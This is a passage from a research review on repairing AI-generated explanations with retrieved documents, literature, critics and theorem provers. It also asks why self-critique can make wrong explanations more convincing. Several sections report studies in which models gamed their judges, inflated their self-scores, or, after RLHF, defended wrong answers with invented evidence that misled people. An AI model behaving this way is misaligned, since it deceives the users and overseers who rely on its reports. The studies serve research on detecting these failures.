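| 8 billion, trained to reason at length | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| 32 billion, trained to reason at length | 25.6% | 52.0% |

A fresh attempt with no new information fixed about half of the errors. Extra context therefore deserves credit for repairs only if adding it fixes more errors than a fresh attempt does, and most of the experiments below lack that comparison.

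### Searching for each claim

The most common extra context is text from a search. *Re-Ex* (2024) describes an early method in which search tools find evidence, a model explains which parts of its response conflict with that evidence, and the model then rewrites the response. Because the method starts only after the response is finished, a wrong fact near the beginning may already have led to several others.

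Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, check the facts while the model is still reasoning:

1. A reasoning model writes a paragraph.
2. A checking model lists the factual claims in it that matter to the question.
3. A search program looks up the question and each claim, and returns three documents per search.
4. The checking model corrects any fact that the documents contradict, changing as few words as possible. If the facts are right or the documents are irrelevant, it leaves the paragraph alone.
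5. The reasoning model continues from the corrected text.

One question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. Without a search, the reasoning model named the wrong director and gave a birth date for that person. A check after the reasoning corrected the name but not the date, because the retrieved documents didn't include the right director's date of birth. A check during the reasoning changed "David Zucker" to "Melanie Mayron" in the first round. The reasoning model then gave a wrong birth date for Mayron, which the second round corrected. Checking during the reasoning probably worked better because the second search could use the right name.

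The table shows how often the final answer exactly matched the answer key. MuSiQue questions, like HotpotQA questions, require combining several facts, while SimpleQA questions each require a single, often obscure fact. Search-o1 is an earlier method in which the reasoning model runs searches while it reasons.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.0% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
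| One search before answering | 42.2% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Search-o1 | 49.2% | 20.7% | 27.4% |
| CheckRLM | 52.6% | 27.2% | 30.4% |

Retrieval helps, but CheckRLM's lead over Search-o1 depends on a large checking model. With a 70-billion-parameter checker and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, CheckRLM averaged 45.4 across five question sets and two scoring methods, compared with 41.5 for Search-o1. With three smaller checkers, CheckRLM averaged between 37.8 and 40.5. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's ability to interpret the documents, or from information it learned in training.

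The method fails when the search doesn't find the fact. The checker then leaves the paragraph unchanged, as it does when the documents confirm it, so unchanged text may not have passed a check. A program that needs a verdict should record whether the documents confirmed the paragraph or the search missed the fact.

Scores fell when Xu and colleagues inserted a summary of the retrieved documents along with the correction. If the search had found nothing relevant, the summary tended to include a remark that the documents contained no useful information. The reasoning model sometimes then treated the question as unanswerable and stopped working on it.

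### When published research contradicts a model

A document can contradict an explanation that describes a model accurately. Suppose a model estimates people's ages from brain scans, and its estimates rise with the strength of a certain brain connection. An explanation that reports this is faithful, even if published research shows that the connection weakens with age. Rewriting the explanation would only hide the model's reliance on the wrong relation.

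Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-REFINE*, therefore use the literature to retrain the program. They first train it several times and keep only the relations that appear consistently. A language model then searches for research on each relation, using a neutral question such as how the connection changes with age. The question leaves out the direction the program learned, so the search doesn't favour studies that agree with it.

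The evidence sets a range of acceptable values, and the method makes the smallest change that brings the program into that range. If the program's slope is +0.12 and the research supports only a slope of zero or below, the target is

```
new slope = min(0.12, 0) = 0
```

Qiao and colleagues then retrain the program towards that target. They keep the new version only if its age estimates stay accurate enough, the relation moves in the intended direction, and other relations don't change too much.

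The test used 1,297 scans from 613 people. After six rounds, the average error in estimated age fell from 4.54 to 4.38 years, or about eight weeks. But retraining towards randomly chosen targets also lowered the error, to 4.46 years, so about half the gain may have nothing to do with the literature. The evidence that the research mattered is stronger for the relations themselves. After retraining, 84% of the intended targets had improved, compared with 53% of them when the constraints were random.

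Published research often supports a weaker claim than the one a repair needs. In one case, studies linked a group of connections to ageing but did not establish whether the connections strengthened or weakened with age. The method correctly increased the importance of these connections without specifying a direction. But a reviewer who audited 37 of the literature records agreed with their scope in only 23 of the 33 cases where the question of scope applied. The main mistake was turning broad evidence about a family of connections into a specific requirement.

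### Looking at the image again

For a question about a picture, the model already had the picture when it wrote the explanation. Looking at it again can still help with a repair if the model has a specific sentence to check. MedCoT doesn't use its captions for repairs.

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair method that tells the model where its error is. A detector reads the model's reasoning and finds the first sentence that misdescribes the image. The model then gets up to three attempts to rewrite that sentence, with an instruction to describe what is visible. It continues its reasoning from the corrected sentence, and the detector checks the new text.

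The researchers tried three detectors with ThinkLite-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, on a set of questions about visual details.

| Detector | Descriptions that were false | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Every row used the same image, so the difference came from the detector. The share of false descriptions fell by about 80% with Claude's pointers, but by only 23% when the model had to find its own mistakes.

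Better descriptions did not reliably improve answers. Using Qwen as the detector removed nearly as many false descriptions as using Claude, but accuracy fell below the starting point. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 questions, so the gain with Claude would be 14 questions and the loss with Qwen nine. Chance could explain part of either change.

Another Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided which descriptions were false. Its labels correlated moderately well with people's (0.69), but two models from the same family may miss the same mistakes. Qwen had a similar result, so shared oversights are less likely to explain the whole improvement.

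Some descriptions stayed false after every repair attempt. Uppaal and colleagues think the model could not recognise what was in the image. A pointer doesn't help in that case, but a measurement or a closer crop might.

### Comparing an explanation with numbers

Explanations are easier to check against numbers than against images. Explanation tools such as SHAP assign each input of a prediction program a score for how much it influenced the result. These scores are hard for non-experts to read, so *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis et al., 2026) uses one language model to turn them into prose and another to compare the prose with the scores. If the second model rejects an explanation, the reason it gives is added to the prompt for the next draft.

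In one example, the program predicts whether someone has a high income. The first draft ranked weekly working hours as the second most important factor instead of the first, and left out race. The verifier reported both mistakes, which could be found by comparing two lists, without any knowledge of incomes.

Even so, the results depended heavily on the verifier. Of 940 explanations labelled by hand, 209 were wrong. Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, accepted 27 of the wrong explanations and rejected 18 of the 731 good ones. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted 200 of the wrong ones, although it had the same scores to compare them with.

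These counts come from the paper's results table. In the paper's text, the number of errors blocked by verification is 164, which is the 182 rejected errors minus the 18 good explanations lost. The paper also swaps the definitions of the two kinds of mistake, but only the reading used here gives a total of 209 wrong explanations.

Mermigkis and colleagues took 65 faulty explanations and allowed up to ten rewrites of each. Three of the four pairs of models produced an accepted explanation in 63 cases, and the fourth did in 64. But only the verifier checked the rewrites, and even Qwen3 had accepted 13% of the wrong explanations in the earlier test, so some of the accepted repairs may still be wrong. People would have to check the final drafts to find out how many.

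The scores also limit what the verifier can catch. If the SHAP scores are misleading about the income program, an explanation that matches them perfectly will be misleading too. The same would apply if a repair prompt used scores for the words in a question to revise a language model's explanation of its own answer.

### A second model's critique

Feedback from a second model may include information that the first model lacks or identify a mistake that it missed. In *Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), one model writes an explanation, and a second model critiques it and suggests a replacement. The first model then uses both to write a final version.

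In one example, the question was where you would borrow coffee if you had none. The writer chose a convenience store. The critic pointed out that the writer had misunderstood borrowing, and the writer changed its answer.

The researchers compared this method with the self-feedback of Self-Refine. People rated how coherent the final explanations were, from 1 to 5. These are the averages when Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, was the writer:

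| Source of the critique | Everyday questions | Health claims |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Cross-Refine, Llama 3 as critic | 4.05 | 4.55 |
| Cross-Refine, Qwen2 as critic | 4.19 | 3.45 |
| Cross-Refine, Mixtral as critic | 4.50 | 3.15 |

All three critics, including Llama 3 itself, helped on everyday questions, so much of the gain over Self-Refine seems to come from the extra suggestion or the different prompts, not from another model's knowledge. On health claims, the outside critics made the explanations less coherent. Wang and colleagues think this is because the models lacked medical knowledge. The ratings cover only ten questions of each kind, with two raters per explanation, and the raters were not medical experts.

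When the smaller Qwen2 wrote the explanations for health claims, outside critics made them slightly more coherent, but raters found misinformation in more of them.

A suggested replacement is riskier than a critique because the writer may copy it. Wang and colleagues used a program to measure how similar the final explanations were to the first drafts and to the suggestions. When Llama 3 wrote both the explanations and the suggestions for health claims, similarity to the suggestion was 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the first draft. A writer that follows the suggestion this closely will probably repeat any mistake in it. Sending only the critique could reduce the risk, but in a test on another task, leaving out the suggestion lowered two of three automatic quality scores.

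### A proof that stops at the gap

A theorem prover checks by fixed logical rules whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) describes a system that translates an explanation into code for a prover called Isabelle. If the proof fails, Isabelle reports the step where it stopped, and a language model uses that information to revise the explanation before the system tries the proof again. The researchers applied the system to science questions and to pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other.

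In the spoon example, the short explanation is "Metal conducts heat better than wood." A prover could not derive from this that the metal spoon feels colder, because the explanation doesn't state that the hand is warmer than the spoons. The proof would stop where heat has to flow out of the hand, and a report of that failure would identify the missing premise for the repair step.

But a prover takes the premises as given. Consider this version of the false explanation:

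1. The metal spoon loses more heat overnight than the wooden one.
2. A spoon that loses more heat is at a lower temperature in the morning.
3. A spoon at a lower temperature feels colder.

The conclusion that the metal spoon feels colder follows from these premises, so the prover would accept this complete but false explanation, even though it would reject the short true one. A thermometer reading would expose the mistake, so a proof check works best together with a source of facts.

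The translation into logic can also go wrong. If the code leaves out a condition from the explanation, the proof may fail even though the explanation is sound. If the code adds a condition, the proof may succeed even though the explanation has a gap. The prover can't detect either problem because it checks only the code.

### Does the model use what it receives?

Useful context can be in the prompt and still have little effect. To measure this, Fan and colleagues changed the image between a model's first answer and its second:

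1. A model sees an image and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers replace the image with a similar one that requires a different answer, but leave the old reasoning in place.
3. The model receives an instruction to reflect and answers again.

The test included only pairs of images for which the model had answered correctly when shown each image alone, so the difficulty of the question alone could not explain a failure. Across 16 models, the share of second answers that fitted the new image ranged from 22.6% to 88.0%.

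The researchers then removed parts of the old reasoning to find out which ones kept the models from answering correctly. Removing the observations, numbers and deductions raised the share of right answers by 44 percentage points more than removing the same amount of other text. Removing only the statement of the old answer had little effect on which answer the models favoured. Deleting a wrong conclusion before a repair is therefore not enough if the false observations behind it remain.

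Old reasoning in the prompt could still affect a model even when its second answer was right. In some of these cases, Fan and colleagues deleted the evidence from the model's new reasoning and had the model continue, with the new image still available. The models then gave the old answer 69% of the time, compared with 7% after the same deletion when the old reasoning had never been in the prompt.

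Asking a model to look again did not reliably help. Fan and colleagues got better results by changing how five models processed the prompt, so that the new answer could not draw on the old reasoning. The share of answers that fitted the new image rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, and the share that repeated the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. But the share that fitted neither image also rose, from about 26% to about 43%. Since the models had answered all of these questions correctly on their own, a completely fresh prompt would probably have worked better.

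This test is harsher than an ordinary repair because the image was swapped. But old reasoning also reduced corrections in the test with ordinary errors, where the image stayed the same.

These results suggest one reason CheckRLM edits false facts directly. The reasoning model then continues from text without the mistake, so it can't reuse the false fact. If a repair prompt adds a correct document but keeps the false paragraph, the model can still use either. If the judge can locate the mistake, the program can correct or remove it. Otherwise, it may be safer to leave out the whole explanation and start again from the question and the new context.

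A developer can test whether a repair uses its context by changing the context and running the repair again. For the spoons, one prompt could give both temperatures as 20 °C, and another could give 15 °C for the metal spoon and 20 °C for the wooden one. If the second repair still describes the spoons as equally warm, the model has not used the changed temperature.

### What each kind of context can check

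No source of context covers every kind of mistake, so the choice depends on what the judge found wrong.

| Context | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Whether a name, date or other recorded fact matches a source | Facts the search doesn't find, or whether the source is right |
| Published research | Whether a general relation has support, and for which group or setting | A more specific claim than the studies support |
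| A second look at an image | Whether a description matches what is visible | Details the model can't recognise, or reasoning that goes beyond the image |
| Scores from an explanation tool | Whether the text gives the factors in the right order and leaves none out | Whether the scores describe the prediction program correctly |
| A second model's critique | Mistakes that the critic can recognise | Claims outside the critic's knowledge, or mistakes that both models make |
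| A theorem prover's report | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and where a step is missing | Whether the premises are true, or whether the code matches the explanation |

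## Why can self-critique make a wrong explanation more convincing?

Suppose a model has learned the false idea that metal loses more heat overnight than wood. Asked about the spoons, it writes, "The metal spoon probably lost more heat overnight, so I think it is colder." When the same model judges this explanation, it relies on the same false idea and accepts the explanation. The polishing step then produces, "Metal loses heat faster than wood. By morning the metal spoon has fallen to a lower temperature, and your fingers notice the difference at once." The physics is still wrong, but the polished version omits "probably" and "I think", which might have led a reader to check.

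Self-critique can make a wrong explanation more convincing when the judge relies on the same false idea as the explanation and the rewrite then removes the hesitation. A judge without that false idea might have caught the mistake before the model polished it, and without the rewrite the reader would at least have seen the hesitation. There is good evidence that models accept their own mistakes, as Gemini did with the chest scan in MedCoT. There is less evidence that rewriting removes hesitation. GPT-3.5 made its explanations sound surer in Steyvers and colleagues' study, but only because it was prompted to, and none of the experiments below counted how often a rewrite removes words like "probably".

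### Confidence, persuasiveness and the judge's score

"More convincing" can refer to several measurements. *Stated confidence* is the certainty expressed in the text, in words or as a percentage. *Persuasiveness* is how likely a reader is to accept the explanation. The *judge's score* is the checking model's rating or verdict, which readers usually don't see.

An explanation's stated confidence, its persuasiveness to readers and its score from a judge can change separately. A rewrite can persuade more readers without claiming more certainty, and a judge can give a higher score to a text that people find no better. Calibration measures only how well stated confidence matches how often a model is right. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, even if every reader believes every answer.

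### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far models overrate their own work. Six models, including GPT-4, translated text, wrote sentences from required words and solved mathematics problems. Each model then criticised and revised its output for up to ten rounds, and the program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the examples.

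In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that once had diabetes but no longer do. A perfect translation scores 0, each minor error subtracts 1 point, and each major error subtracts 5.

| GPT-4's translation | Score from a person | Score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
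| "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

The revisions changed the wording but still wrongly said that the mice developed diabetes instead of recovering from it. When GPT-4 instead received feedback from a program that could see the correct translation, its second revision corrected this error, and a person scored it −1. The program gave the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correct wording.

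A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from three of the models before and after ten rounds. The translations had not become measurably more accurate, although they were more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic measure. Over the same rounds, GPT-4's average self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6.

Some of this growth would occur even if a model had no preference for its own writing. If the model's scores contain random errors and the program keeps only the revisions that score higher, the program will tend to keep revisions that were scored too high. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without any revision. When Llama 2 picked the best of its own translations by its own score, the bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

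In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times, using scores and feedback from a second copy of GPT-3.5 acting as judge. Teachers and humanities graduates, three per essay, scored every version by the same criteria. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. People saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. The researchers also found a way to reduce this inflation in the judge's scores.

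A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the human ones, so a model judging its own kind of writing was not enough to cause the inflation. The inflation was worst when the writer and the judge both saw the same three previous rounds, and it was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and people did think its later essays were better.

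Both studies used models that are now old, and essays have no reference answer. But the finding about shared history is another reason to hide the writer's working from the judge, as Aletheia does.

### Does repeated review make a model surer?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked at confidence instead of scores. Two small models, Llama 2 and a version of Llama trained to reason at length, answered questions from 57 subjects and then revised their answers over several rounds. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its words, and sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. The *expected calibration error* is then

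```
ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|
```

If all answers fall into one group, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60%, the calibration error is 0.3. Huang and colleagues report that this error grew as the models revised, and that by the fifth round high-confidence answers were right less often than at the start. But confidence here comes from word probabilities, which readers never see, so the result does not show that the text sounded surer.

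The study also tested when to recalibrate, meaning to adjust the probabilities afterwards to match accuracy. A single adjustment after all the rounds gave the lowest error, although the abstract recommends adjusting after every round. Adjusting first and then revising could leave Llama 2 with a higher error than no adjustment. That makes sense, because an adjustment made for the first answers may not fit the revised ones.

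*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that self-critique can raise or lower a model's stated confidence. Four models critiqued their own answers and confidence for up to five rounds on six sets of questions. A Llama model became less confident over the rounds and a Qwen model became more confident, while two models trained to reason at length mostly stayed the same. On average, the critiques worsened calibration on factual questions and slightly improved it in mathematics. This difference is unsurprising, since facts are harder to check from the text alone.

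### When training makes errors harder to spot

Training that rewards approval can make an explanation more persuasive even without critique. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In this method, developers collect people's ratings, train a program to predict them, and then train a language model to write text that the program rates highly.

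In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. They judged arguments from the model before and after training, without knowing which version they were reading. In the other task, computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

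The training hardly improved accuracy, but people approved of the outputs more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A second version of the training, based on general ratings of chatbots, raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. With the first version of the training, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than random guessing.

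Wen and colleagues asked the participants for feedback to learn why they had missed the errors. The trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue or contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some wrong programs also passed every test the participants wrote.

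The time limits were tight, and people with an hour per passage would probably have caught more. The study did not involve self-critique, but it is relevant because the model was never told to deceive anyone. The model only had to get better at satisfying a checker that made mistakes, and a self-critique loop also selects for text that does this.

### Training against a model's own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, replaced the human checker with the model itself. Most of the experiments used Qwen3 models and GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. The prompt required a short answer in a fixed format, with the models' long reasoning switched off, to keep accuracy low. Training then went as follows:

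1. The model writes four answers, each with brief working, to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model judges each answer without seeing the gold answer.
3. For each question, the program pairs an answer that the judge accepted with one that it rejected.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the accepted answer and less likely to write the rejected one.
5. The steps repeat with the updated model.

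A separate program compared the final answers with the gold answers only to measure the results. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate for the four-billion-parameter model rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

The difference between the acceptance rate and accuracy is the amount by which the judge overstates the writer's success. The judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so

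```
acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false rejection)
           + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance

gap = acceptance − accuracy
    = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance − accuracy × false rejection
```

False rejection is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. Training added about 0.23, bringing the average gap to 0.735. Most of that gap existed before training because the judge was already poor and the writer was usually wrong.

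The added overstatement came from changes in the answers. Zhou used the original, untrained model to judge answers to 128 test questions from both before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The newly persuasive answers were shorter on average, so the judge wasn't simply favoring longer answers, as readers did in Steyvers and colleagues' study. They looked tidy but contained faulty arithmetic. When training rewarded agreement with the gold answer instead of the judge's approval, the judge's overstatement hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points.

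The trained answers also misled other models. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the writer) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| The small Qwen3, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

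Llama, from another developer, accepted the fewest wrong answers, so a different judge does help. But requiring three different judges to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers, with an average of 65% over all three runs. The judges made many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, only about 47% of the wrong answers would have passed all three in this run. Using the three judges' agreement as the training reward made things worse, because the writer learned to write answers that all three accepted.

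### Where the gap was small

The experiment set out to keep accuracy low, and the results were much less dramatic where the writer was usually right.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, arithmetic, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion, arithmetic, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
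| 4 billion, arithmetic, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4 billion, questions about common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou's upper limit on the gap, 1 − accuracy, is mostly a matter of arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. The limit could fail only if accuracy fell during training, though Zhou presents it as a prediction that experiments could disprove. The experiments do show how close the gap comes to this limit.

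The judge can also miss many errors even when the gap is small. With reasoning switched on, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was small because only about one answer in six was wrong. Someone who receives a wrong answer is no better protected than before, and may be less suspicious because the system is usually right.

The effect was also less consistent with other writer models. With a Gemma model as both writer and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama, which judged its own answers more strictly.

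The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and none revised an explanation after reading a critique. Zhou tested training and selection in separate experiments. In the selection experiment, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the same model's verdicts determined which one to keep. Choosing from 16 programs instead of one raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The selection experiment is closer to ordinary use, because redrafting until the judge accepts also selects by the judge's verdict. No people read the answers, so "convincing" in the paper's title means convincing to language models.

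### Making the judge answer first

A judge that solves the problem before comparing answers is much harder to fool. In Zhou's experiments, the original prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently. A stronger prompt also told it to recalculate and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on 128 test questions. When the program required the judge to write "My answer:" and a result before any comparison, and accepted the writer's answer only if the two matched, false acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the writer's answer stayed in the prompt. Hiding the writer's answer worked about as well on the full test, and the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers.

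If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by giving the same wrong answer. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which Zhou puts at about 7%. When used as a training reward, the same check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but accuracy did not improve.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the judge was far better at these problems than the writer. The writer, with its reasoning suppressed, got about 20% right on the full test, while the judge's own answers were right 93% of the time. Anyone with such a judge could discard the writer's answer and use the judge's. Having the judge answer first can do harm when the judge is weak. In the coding experiment, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for the judge with eight billion parameters, but raised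 it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The method also can't catch an error that the writer and judge share. If both have learned that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, the judge will write 1958 first and then accept 1958. The method also checks only the final answer, so a judge that commits to "the metal spoon" would accept the story about overnight cooling. To check an explanation, the judge would have to commit to the claims that matter, such as the temperature of each spoon in the morning, before reading the writer's version. None of these studies tested that.

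### A critic that sees only the facts

Another approach is to hide whatever might bias the critic toward approval. In *Beyond Persuasion*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied film-recommendation chatbots, which may describe *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy to someone who asked for one. The researchers found that an existing chatbot's less truthful explanations shared more wording with what the user had said and less with the facts about the film.

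Their system, PC-CRS, works in these steps:

1. A model picks a persuasive strategy, such as citing awards or other viewers' ratings, and drafts an explanation from the conversation and the film's details.
2. A critic lists the claims in the draft and compares them with the film's details. It does not see the conversation.
3. If the critic finds a false claim, the model rewrites the explanation using the critique, the conversation and the film's details.
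4. The critic checks again, for at most two rounds.

GPT-4o rated how well the explanations matched the facts, from 1 to 5. PC-CRS scored 4.15 and 4.20 on two sets of conversations, compared with 3.87 and 3.85 for the best earlier systems. It was also rated more persuasive. GPT-4o estimated how much it would want to watch each film after reading only the title, after reading the explanation, and after reading the full facts, and the persuasiveness score was

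```
(interest after explanation − interest after title)
÷ (interest after full facts − interest after title)
```

A score of 1 means the explanation raised interest exactly as much as the facts would. The measure is flawed because an explanation that oversells a film can score above 1 and count as even better.

When Qin and colleagues put moderately truthful explanations through more rounds of critique, the explanations became more truthful but sometimes less persuasive, because the model usually just deleted the false claims. This is the opposite of what happened to the translations and essays. It is a good sign, because an explanation should lose some of its appeal when a critique removes an appealing false claim.

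The researchers removed the whole refinement stage in one test, but did not compare their critic with one that could read the conversation, so it's unclear how much the critic's limited view contributed. Most of the ratings came from GPT-4o, whose scores agreed only moderately with people's (correlations of about 0.6). The method also needs a reliable record to check against. A film database provides one, but many questions have no such record.

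### Training a model to criticise its confidence

Zong and colleagues then trained models on critiques of confidence. For about 2,000 questions, a small model gave an answer and a confidence level. GPT-4o compared the model's reasoning with a reference solution and wrote a critique of the confidence. For example, if the model had been 50% sure of a wrong answer, the critique might explain the mistake and suggest lowering the confidence to 20%. The small model learned to produce these critiques from the question, its answer and its confidence.

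The table shows accuracy and calibration error for confidence in the answer. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, MATH-Perturb has altered competition problems, and ComparisonQA has questions about single facts.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, before → after training | Error before | Error with self-critique only | Error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 65.1% → 69.0% | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
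| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrategyQA | 58.5% → 66.8% | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 40.0% | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 69.1% | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ComparisonQA | 69.7% → 70.0% | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.6% | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

Training on critiques reduced the error on both kinds of reasoning questions but not on questions about single facts. It also worked better than training on suggested confidence levels alone, so the reasons given in the critiques appear to help.

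The models' stated confidence may not have fallen, though. On StrategyQA, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose by 8.3 points and its calibration error fell by 8.5. If a model is overconfident throughout, every extra right answer reduces the error even if its stated confidence never changes. Qwen's results on MATH-Perturb suggest the same, since they are consistent with an average confidence of about 99% both before and after training. The StrategyQA and MATH-Perturb percentages are also consistent with test sets of only about 230 questions each, in which case Qwen's gain on MATH-Perturb would be five more correct answers.

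A second measure does show some progress. It is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For the DeepSeek model, this rose from 0.56 to 0.63 on StrategyQA. It also rose on MATH-Perturb, from 0.27 to 0.33, but a score below 0.5 means the model still tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. A reader who relied on the model's confidence on MATH-Perturb would be misled more often than one who ignored it.

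### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also reward calibrated confidence directly. Suppose a model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable reward is

```
reward = 1 − (c − y)²
```

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c², which is highest when c equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.60 if it always claims certainty, and 0.76 if it states 60%. Overstating its confidence therefore lowers its reward, but can raise it if the model is rewarded for the judge's approval instead.

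The correctness label y has to come from a reliable check, such as a gold answer, a program's tests or a proof checker. If it comes from the judge's verdict, the model learns to predict how often the judge will accept its answers. The writer in Zhou's main experiment would then state about 94% confidence while being right 20% of the time.

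## Does a revised explanation still show how the answer was reached?

Suppose a pupil asks which spoon will feel colder and adds, "My teacher says the metal one." The model answers "metal" because the teacher said so, but explains its answer by saying, "Your teacher is right, because metal loses more heat overnight." The judge rejects this explanation because the physics is wrong. After receiving the thermometer reading, the model writes a correct explanation of how metal draws heat from a warm hand.

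The new explanation is valid, but conduction played no part in the model's answer. If the teacher had said "wood", the model would have answered "wood". The first explanation mentioned the teacher, so the repair made the explanation more correct but less faithful to how the model reached its answer.

After a revision corrects the physics in an explanation, a judge that checks only the physics can't tell whether the explanation shows how the model reached its answer. A repair that keeps the original answer can only give better reasons for what the model had already decided. If the model instead writes new reasoning and then answers again, that reasoning may have produced the second answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached the first.

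### Rewriting an explanation to make it more faithful

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried to make revision serve faithfulness instead of correctness. Their method, SR-NLE, uses one model throughout, with no extra training:

1. The model answers a question without giving reasons.
2. It receives the question and its answer, and explains its choice in about two short sentences.
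3. It receives feedback on the explanation.
4. It rewrites the explanation, or repeats it if nothing needs to change.
5. The rewriting continues for up to three rounds. The answer stays the same.

The feedback is either a written critique or a list of the five words in the question that mattered most to the answer. The model writes the critique in response to a prompt about whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning and what is missing.

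Wang and Atanasova made these lists in three ways. The simplest was to have the model score the words itself. The second used the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it generates the next one. The third, integrated gradients, estimates each word's contribution by gradually changing a neutral input into the real one and tracking the effect on the output.

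Wang and Atanasova argue that a model is best placed to judge its own explanations because only it has access to its internal reasoning. But the critique prompt contains only the question, the answer and the explanation, which an outside critic could also read. The model may process the question much as it did before, but it has no record of what it computed the first time. Attention weights and gradients do come from the model's own computation, though the researchers acknowledge that attention weights may not consistently show which words mattered.

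### The inserted-word test

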